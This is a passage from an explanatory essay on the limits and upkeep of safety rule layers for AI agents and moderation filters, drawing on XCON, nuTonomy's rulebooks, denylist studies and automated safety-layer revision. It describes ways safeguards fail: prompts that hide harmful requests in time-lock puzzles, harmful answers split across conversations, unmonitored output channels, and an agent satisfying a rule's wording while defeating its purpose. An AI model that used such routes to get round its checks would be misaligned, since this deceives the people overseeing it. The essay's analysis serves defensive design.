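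Several of the theorem's premises do not hold for practical filters. The first fails because real models stop at a maximum length. The number of possible outputs is therefore finite, and a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous table of verdicts, although no general method can fill in that table for an undecidable policy. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. They add that judging what a program will do is still difficult in practice, as makers of antivirus software have found.

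The third premise requires perfection, which few buyers need. A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted text as rarely as one likes. The proof doesn't give a practical way to build that filter, but it means that undecidability sets no minimum error rate.

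A low average error rate doesn't show that a filter will withstand attackers, because they look for its errors instead of following a fixed pattern of use. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden text through half the time. A million requests then produce 50 successful attacks, even if the filter makes no mistakes on the other 999,900. The same is true when the policy is decidable.

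One of the proofs is about an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly and without limit. People don't do this, and Amer and colleagues say their result about this reader is not a theorem about persuasion.

#### The argument from computing time

Even when a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. If a prompt hid a harmful request in such a puzzle, a model with enough time could solve it, but a much faster filter could not tell the prompt from an innocent one.

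Their theorem about prompts depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The filter must run much faster than the model and have no access to the model's internal workings. It must let innocent prompts through, and these must be varied enough for a disguised harmful prompt to blend in. Finally, the model must solve the puzzle and obey what it finds.

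The last assumption limits the result most, because Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They show that a fast prompt filter can't make some models safe, but not whether any model in use is one of them. They defend the construction by pointing out that flaws in cryptography that looked artificial have later proved costly, as when thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to guarantee that a filter will work, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own filter will fail.

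This theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would have to make sure such a filter was safe, and could then use it in place of the model. They also prove a separate result about outputs, in which even a filter that takes longer to run than the model fails, but this too concerns specially constructed models and a specially chosen standard of harm.

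Both arguments are about predicting harm from a text. A layer that checks actions as they happen doesn't have to predict anything. Amer and colleagues prove that such a layer can be perfect if someone has listed the harmful actions and the layer sees every action and can stop it. It can easily handle the program with the long calculation, because it waits and blocks the deletion if the program attempts it. This is the best theoretical argument for putting rules on an agent's tool calls. But when the action is handing over a text, the layer again has to predict harm from that text. Saving a file, for example, is harmless in itself, and the harm depends on what the file contains.

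### Channels the layer does not check

Even a perfect rule for one channel does not prevent harm through another. Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file works only if the layer recognises every way of sending a message. He notes that some may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. An agent might be able to send an email, post to a shared calendar, or save a document in a folder that outsiders can read. LeanGuard checks tool calls but not the text of replies, so another safeguard would have to catch harm there.

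Rules on social platforms often leave pictures and sound unchecked. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how communities that promote eating disorders have moved some of their signals into images and audio, where a text filter can't find them. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* reports that some users now avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. These users are hard to count because researchers who collect posts by hashtag won't find their posts.

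Safety systems can also leave some languages largely unchecked. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which software flags tweets and people review them. With the number of reviewers that platforms reported, exposure to hate speech fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Full automation would not have solved the problem, because in every language the software either missed much of the hate speech or removed a lot of harmless text.

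The fix is to send every action through the checker, which security engineers call complete mediation. Giving the agent a single gateway, with no direct access to the network or the file system, closes by default any channel nobody thought of. This is safer than trying to list every channel, because the list can miss one. The agent must also be unable to change the rule layer's code or records. Complete mediation is much harder on a platform where people post freely, because the platform can send pictures through a checker but still needs a checker that understands them.

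### The same effect in another form

The best-documented case of this route began in 2012, when Instagram restricted some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and users began respelling them. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 that used 17 of the restricted tags or their variants. They counted 672 variants, an average of about 40 per original tag.

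About 51% of the posts contained at least one variant and none of the original tags. Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter over the same period and found rapid growth in respelling only on Instagram. Twitter's users may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the growth the ban caused, but it makes it unlikely that ordinary misspelling explains most of it.

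The respellings also moved further from the originals over time. Stewart and colleagues measured this by edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. "Tikkitz" is three edits from "tickets".

| Edits from the original tag | Different variants | Posts containing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

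A filter that tolerated one edit would have matched the largest group, but it would also wrongly match words like "wicket", "picket" and "thicket", which are all one edit from "ticket". Tolerating four edits doesn't work for short words, because any four-letter word is within four edits of every other four-letter word. A moderator can instead add each variant to the list as it appears, but new variants will get through until they are added.

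Newcomers spread the respellings the most, especially those who ended up staying for a long time. Posts with more heavily altered tags also got more likes. The respellings may therefore have become a sign of belonging, which would give people a reason to keep changing them even if the filter never blocked the new versions.

The ban may also have separated the people most at risk from everyone else. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts with the variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. This doesn't prove that the ban harmed anyone, since people who were already worse off may have been more likely to adopt the variants. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations, or having the search box offer recovery-related terms.

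#### How far a code can go

Someone who wants a large audience can disguise a message only so far, because readers still have to understand it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off. They altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, each to five degrees, which gave 700 versions. They then tested whether seven language models could detect the misinformation and, separately, recover the original words.

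With GPT-4o-mini, replacing an average of 2.7 words with code words was enough for half of the statements to escape detection. But after a single replacement, the model could already recover the original word only 40% of the time. When spellings were altered instead, the model could usually recover the words, and it still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest degree of alteration.

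This suggests that a language model is good at catching respelled words, which an exact word list misses. It is weaker evidence about code words, because Fillies and colleagues tested models in place of human readers. A community that has used a code for months will understand it much better than a model that has not seen it before, so its members can disguise a message more heavily and still understand it.

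Platforms can also ban a group instead of filtering its vocabulary. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) found that after Reddit banned whole communities, members who stayed on Reddit used less in-group language. The size of the drop depended on how the researchers chose the words to track. With one method, most members of some communities stopped using the words completely, but many had used them only one to three times before the ban. With another, which picked more widely used words, there was no community where most members stopped. A drop on Reddit also doesn't show whether people kept using the language elsewhere.

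#### Rules on effects

Agents can also reach a forbidden result through an action the rule doesn't cover. A script that looks for one deletion command won't detect a different command that removes the same folder, and no list of commands is likely to be complete. This can happen without anyone attacking the system. The delivery robot that learned to pass pedestrians just outside the slow zone followed the wording of its rule but defeated the rule's purpose.

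Engineers can prevent many workarounds by writing rules about an action's effect rather than the command or wording used to request it. If the operating system denies an agent permission to delete anything in a folder, the agent can't get around the rule by trying a different command. A payment rule can check how much money leaves the account and where it goes, however the agent phrased the request. Such rules require an effect that software can observe, such as a change in a bank balance. Text moderation can't rely on them fully because software can't observe a reader's state of mind.

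### Harmful sums of permitted steps

Suppose a shop's agent needs a manager's approval for any refund above £100. If it issues five refunds of £90 to the same customer, every refund passes and the shop pays out £450 without approval. The rule layer checks each refund correctly but keeps no record of the earlier ones.

This can be fixed by giving the layer a memory, often a very small one. Schneider's rule about files and messages needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The layer starts in the first state, moves to the second when the agent reads a file, and from then on blocks all outgoing messages. For refunds, it would keep a running total for each customer and require approval once the total passes £100.

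The designer has to decide what the total covers. The agent can pay £90 every day if the total resets at midnight, and a customer can reset it by starting a new conversation if it covers only one. Glukhov and colleagues raise this problem for chatbots, where someone can request harmless pieces of a harmful answer in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. A memory attached to the user's account would catch some of these attempts, but not those spread across several accounts. It would also reduce users' privacy, because the system would have to store and compare what they ask.

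Risks add up as refunds do, which is how the shield in the four-step task described earlier let a policy exceed its risk limit. The stricter alternative mentioned there amounts to a single risk budget for the whole task, which the layer reduces at every step.

Memory can also make a layer far too strict. When FORGE refused every consequential call after an agent had read untrusted text, the agent completed only a third of its ordinary tasks. Where actions can wait, a gentler option is to hold them back, as Ligatti and colleagues describe, and check them together. A manager could then see that five pending refunds all go to one person.

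### Approval by habit and switching the layer off

A layer that refers decisions to a person depends on that person's attention. Suppose an agent asks its user for permission 60 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who approves everything without reading it will make a mistake only about once every 17 days, and so will have little reason to start reading more carefully.

Amer and colleagues argue that an approval step that is only a formality is not responsible oversight, and that the people in charge need the information, time and authority to challenge the system. Their argument is ethical, and they don't measure how people behave. There is some evidence of this from the F-16, whose pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too early.

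A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve by habit, because most requests may deserve approval. A company could test for this by occasionally inserting a plainly harmful request, with the action disabled, and measuring how often people reject it, which would give a catch rate for the human part of the layer.

The main fix is to ask the user for approval less often. If rules approved routine lookups automatically and left three requests a day for the user in our example, that user would see about 50 in those 17 days. One in 50 would be harmful instead of one in 1,000, provided that the lookups really were safe. Progent comes close to this by requiring approval only for changes that widen the agent's permissions.

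The wording of a request also matters, because users can't judge one that only asks "Allow this tool call?" A request such as "Send £800 to an account you have never paid before?" shows them what the call will do and what is unusual about it. These details should come from the call itself and the bank's records, because an agent that has been misled may also write a misleading summary.

People are more likely to switch off a rule layer if it keeps interrupting them and doesn't allow narrower exceptions. An engineer who needs to delete one protected folder should be able to get an hour's permission to do so, with a record of who granted it. If the only control turns off every rule, she will probably use it, and she may forget to turn the rules back on.

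## The cost of keeping rules up to date

Closing a gap in a rule layer usually means adding a rule, which somebody then has to maintain for as long as it stays there. Suppose an online shop starts selling digital gift cards, and some customers ask the shop's agent to refund cards they have already spent. The shop adds a rule that the agent may not refund a gift card once anyone has viewed its code. Writing the rule might take an afternoon, but it creates several other kinds of work.

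| Kind of work | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Writing rules for new hazards | Somebody notices the fraud, finds the database field that records viewings, and writes the rule |
| Adding exceptions | Some codes don't work, and a customer can't discover this without viewing the code |
| Resolving conflicts | An older rule forbids closing a complaint about a faulty product without a refund, so the agent can neither refund a viewed card nor close the complaint |
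| Retesting after changes | The supplier of the refund tool renames a field that the rule reads, or the shop switches to a new model |
| Handling appeals | A customer says her son opened the email, and a person has to decide whether to pay her |
| Removing dead rules | The shop stops selling gift cards, but the rule stays in the layer |

The rules need retesting even if nobody has changed them. If the renamed field now looks empty, for example, a fail-closed layer will refuse every gift-card refund. A new model can also change the catch rate, as retraining did for the simulated car.

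Rules that are no longer needed are hard to identify. A rule that hasn't been triggered for a year may be useless, or it may guard against something rare. A hazard that occurs at random about once every five years has an 82% chance of not occurring in a given year. Engineers therefore have good reason to leave old rules alone, but anyone who later changes the layer has to work out whether those rules are still needed.

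### Pairs of rules grow faster than rules

A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. Ten rules give 45 pairs, and a hundred give 4,950. At a minute per pair, a person could check the shorter list in 45 minutes, but the longer one would take more than two working weeks. Adding one rule to the longer list creates a hundred more pairs to check, even if the rule is no harder to write than earlier ones.

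Most pairs of rules never interact, since a rule about refunds has little to do with one about resetting passwords. If a hundred rules fall into ten separate groups of ten, only 450 pairs need checking. But somebody has to keep the groups separate, and a change to something all the groups use, such as the record of who has logged in, can affect every one of them.

Checking rules in pairs can also miss conflicts among three rules. Suppose a shop must pay refunds within 24 hours, every refund needs a manager's approval, and managers approve nothing at weekends. Any two of these rules are compatible, but no one can follow all three when a customer requests a refund on a Friday night. Checking every group of three in a set of a hundred rules would take 161,700 checks.

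### XCON's growth from 250 rules to 6,200

The best-documented history of a large rule set comes from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker. DEC's customers chose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were unique, and staff had to check whether the parts would fit and run together. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University built a program of if-then rules for this job, first called R1 and later XCON. XCON didn't guard a learned policy, so its history is evidence about maintaining rules, not about safety.

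McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives the rule counts up to 1980. Later counts come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite |
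| December 1980 | 850 | New tasks and corrections added |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC's own staff take over maintenance |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

McDermott guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed. It contained a third, because special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. Most of the rules added in late 1980 met new demands. About 250 supported three new capabilities, including planning where the cabinets would stand in a room, and about 100 filled gaps that users had reported.

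The rewrite took four months of one person's work, a month more than the prototype. It removed about 150 rules by cutting repetition, replacing groups of special rules with general ones and simplifying the method. Using a newer rule language and removing unnecessary tests accounted for most of the other savings. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a rule set hard to understand, and he expected XCON to need rewriting again.

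He also reports that two of the new capabilities required almost no change to existing rules, so the number of pairs may overstate the work of updating them. XCON grouped its rules by subtask, and when two rules applied and one was a special case of the other, the software chose the more specific rule. This settled many conflicts automatically, but it also let a new specific rule displace an older general one without anyone noticing.

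#### Testing, complaints and staff

Before DEC adopted the program, six experts spent about 58 hours checking its output for 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at DEC expected it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

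The reports divided fairly evenly into five kinds: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong data about components, errors in the order, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only about two-fifths concerned the rules, but somebody had to investigate every report to find out which ones did. Appeals against a safety layer create the same work, since a mistaken complaint can take as long to investigate as a justified one.

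By the end of 1980, DEC had a group of 12 working on the program, five of whom maintained and extended the software. They needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. According to Polit, about a year passed before the group could take over from the university. DEC later trained maintainers for its rule-based systems with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. If half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, DEC was changing about 12 rules per working day. DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

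A safety layer's rules may not change as fast as XCON's, which described a product range that DEC kept updating. A car's rule for stopping distance can stay the same for years. Rules for software agents are closer to XCON's, since the tools they govern change often. Word lists also change often. Under China's standard, for example, providers should update their keyword libraries at least weekly.

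Nobody can work out a cost per rule from this history. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system but gave no amount, and the staff numbers and the yearly rate of change come from different years. Public descriptions of current rule layers rarely give staff hours or spending either. On Reddit, volunteers write and maintain many of the rules, so much of the work wouldn't appear in a company's accounts.

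### A denylist revised four times in five weeks

A small protection task can also need many rules. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow. Files in such a program can contain unpublished or licensed models, which the agent must not read because anything it reads leaves the machine. Roy kept a denylist of commands to protect one folder and one file, and revised it during ordinary work.

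| Version | Rules | Different commands | Commands added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The last column shows that Roy had stopped adding commands, not that the list was complete. The 30 rules in the fourth revision fixed a different problem, which was that fifteen commands had rules protecting the folder but not the file. The software that generated the list did not check that the two sets of rules matched. Each rule names one command and one target, so the rule language cannot require equal protection for the folder and the file.

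In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 denylists from public software projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were incomplete. Lists meant to block specific operations needed an average of 217 more commands.

Over seven weeks, Roy also counted 64 times that the agent's rules refused a command, including five deliberate tests. In 54 cases, the agent had joined several commands together and the software refused them all because only one broke a rule. For example, if the agent asked to delete an old build folder, configure the program and compile it, a rule against deletion would stop all three steps. At least four refusals involved a protected target, and none blocked ordinary work on the protected files. These counts don't show how much time the refusals wasted or how long Roy spent on the list.

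### Rulebooks and a van in the lane

XCON settles conflicts by preferring the more specific rule, but people can also rank the rules in advance. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues explain how nuTonomy, a self-driving company, did this. In a rulebook, each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car with good reason to speed does so as briefly as possible.

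The rulebook then ranks the rules by priority, although it can leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly.

Suppose a parked van blocks part of a car's lane. The car can wait behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line to leave more room. The rules below follow an example from Censi and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. The first rule scores 1 if the car gets stuck. The others score the number of metres by which the car is too close to the van or over the line.

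| Rule, highest priority first | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not get stuck behind an obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at least 1 metre from obstacles | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The highest-ranked rule, avoiding getting stuck, eliminates waiting behind the van. The next rule, keeping a metre away, eliminates squeezing past, so the car crosses the line. If staying in the lane ranked above keeping a metre away, the car would squeeze past instead. If avoiding getting stuck ranked last, the car would wait indefinitely, because waiting breaks neither of the other rules.

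A real rulebook would put a rule against collisions at the top. If another car were coming the other way, that rule would rule out crossing before it had passed, and our car would squeeze past the van. It would be better to wait for the other car to pass and then cross. The same ranking would prefer this, but only if the planner considered it, because a rulebook ranks only the outcomes that the planner compares.

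#### What the ranking decides

The order of two rules can change which vehicle a car hits and at what speed. In one test, Censi and colleagues made a planner detect two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, with no way to avoid a collision. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When a rule against at-fault collisions ranked higher, the planner kept the car in its lane, where the collision would be faster but not the car's fault, because the other vehicle was on the wrong side of the road.

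Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations, rather than engineers, should set the rules and priorities that most affect safety and liability. These regulations would be developed after public debate, and manufacturers would settle the details.

Ranking rules doesn't remove the work of adding new ones. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve the existing order of outcomes only if it ranks below every other rule. In that position, it affects only choices between outcomes that the older rules left undecided. A new safety rule usually has to rank higher to be useful, and it can then change decisions that engineers had already tested.

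Suppose engineers add a rule against scaring farm animals, and a cow is standing next to the opposite lane when our car reaches the van. The car still crosses the line if the new rule ranks last, but squeezes past the van if it ranks above keeping a metre from obstacles. The engineers therefore have to retest overtaking as well as encounters with cows.

nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in around a dozen ranked groups. That would raise the number of pairs from 105 to 19,900. Ranking the groups would settle conflicts between rules in different groups, leaving about 1,600 pairs inside them. Even so, an estimate of 200 rules supports the complaint of end-to-end developers that explicit rules struggle to cover all of driving.

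### Allowlists and operating-system limits

Missing entries are easier to notice in an allowlist than in a denylist. If a denylist omits a harmful command, the command runs and nobody gets an error message. An agent that needs a command missing from its allowlist can't finish its work, so its user complains. Allowlists still need maintenance, but people have a reason to report what is missing.

Allowlists can also be easier to audit. Roy points to a 1985 design by Boebert and Kain in which a table lists what each group of programs may do to each type of file, and the system refuses everything else. An auditor can check the whole policy by reading the table, whereas reading every rule is no longer practical when a denylist has several hundred.

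An allowlist saves the most maintenance when an agent has a narrow job. A refund agent with six tools needs six entries, plus conditions on how the tools are used. A general coding agent may need hundreds of programs, and its user will keep asking for more. An allowlist can also need little maintenance because it forbids too much, as with the read-only policy that left LeanGuard's travel and finance agents unable to complete any tasks.

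Limits enforced by the operating system can replace many command rules with a few rules about files. Protecting Roy's folder and file would take two entries, and nobody would have to update them when a new command appeared. But Roy wants to keep the agent from reading the protected files while still letting the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, read them. Both run under the same user account, so a limit based only on accounts or file locations can't distinguish them. Some operating systems can enforce different permissions for different programs, but setting this up requires administrator rights that many users don't have.

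A user without those rights can move the protected files to a second account and have a trusted program there build the software on request. This reduces the number of command rules but creates other work. A person has to maintain the build instructions, because the agent must not be able to edit them. Someone also has to decide how much of the compiler's output the agent may see. The agent can't correct its code if it learns only that the build failed, but the full error message may include a line from a protected file. Roy therefore recommends this arrangement for protected files that seldom change and are separate from the code the agent edits.

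### Checking for conflicts automatically

Software can compare rules much faster than people can. At a thousandth of a second per pair, it would check all 4,950 pairs from a hundred rules in about five seconds. A more general solver can also search for situations where no action is permitted, such as the Friday-night refund. The rules must be in a form the software can interpret, which is another reason to write "within 24 hours" instead of "promptly".

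Preventing some mistakes doesn't require a solver. Roy now generates the denylist from a single inventory of protected targets, which closes the gap that the fourth revision had to fix. This takes little work and prevents a common maintenance error, updating one copy of a rule and forgetting another.

An automated check can detect that two rules conflict, but it cannot determine which should take priority. In the gift-card example, it could report that the agent may neither refund the card nor close the complaint. Somebody at the shop would still have to decide whether to risk fraud or risk turning away an honest customer. The software also cannot find a missing rule unless somebody has first specified what the rules should achieve.

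### Rules revised by language models

A language model can draft rules quickly, but some of the rules OpenAI's o1 wrote for AgentSpec were too narrow and others were too broad. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful process in *SHE*. In their system, GPT-5.5 analyzed recordings of an agent's failures and proposed limited changes to the agent's safety layer. This layer consisted of a set of rules, a policy on tools, general instructions, and notes about failures that earlier changes had not fixed. The system kept a change only if it improved safety in tests without making the agent less useful.

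The team used 15 tasks to revise the layer and reserved 185 for the final test. Each task appeared once without an attack and five times with different attacks. The last column shows the results when the researchers restored the original rules but kept the other revisions.

| | No safety layer | Original layer | Revised layer | Revised layer with original rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding | 34.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
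| Unsafe behaviour without an attack | 42.9% | 25.7% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Usefulness under attack | 38.7% | 33.5% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

The original layer accounts for most of the reduction in attacks, and the automated revisions mainly restored usefulness that the layer had taken away. Changes to the rules contributed little. Restoring the original tool policy had a larger effect, raising successful attacks to 7.3%, and restoring the original notes raised them to 7.7%. The notes are text for the model to read and are not enforced, so these results are better evidence for automatically revising a whole safety layer than for revising its hand-written rules.

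GPT-5.5 also judged the results in the table, which could have biased the scores towards its own revisions. On a separate benchmark not used in the revisions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

Automated revision can also make a layer worse. The researchers tested a version of another safety layer, SafeHarness, that learned from recordings. Successful attacks rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, and usefulness fell from 31.6% to 25.4%. Qu and colleagues attribute such setbacks to layers whose parts depend closely on one another, so a change meant for one part affects the rest. Keeping rules in separate groups therefore helps both models and people revise them.

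The process replaces some staff time with computing. Running 15 tasks in six versions, twice each, takes 180 runs per round, or 3,600 over the experiment's 20 rounds, before counting the tests of proposed changes. A company would also need people to review the new rules. In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The safety target did not allow the agent to install apps for the user, so GPT-5.5 wrote rules that let the agent recommend apps but not install them. A company selling a phone assistant might want the opposite rule, and more recordings of failures wouldn't reveal this, because the benchmark had already defined installing the app as a failure.
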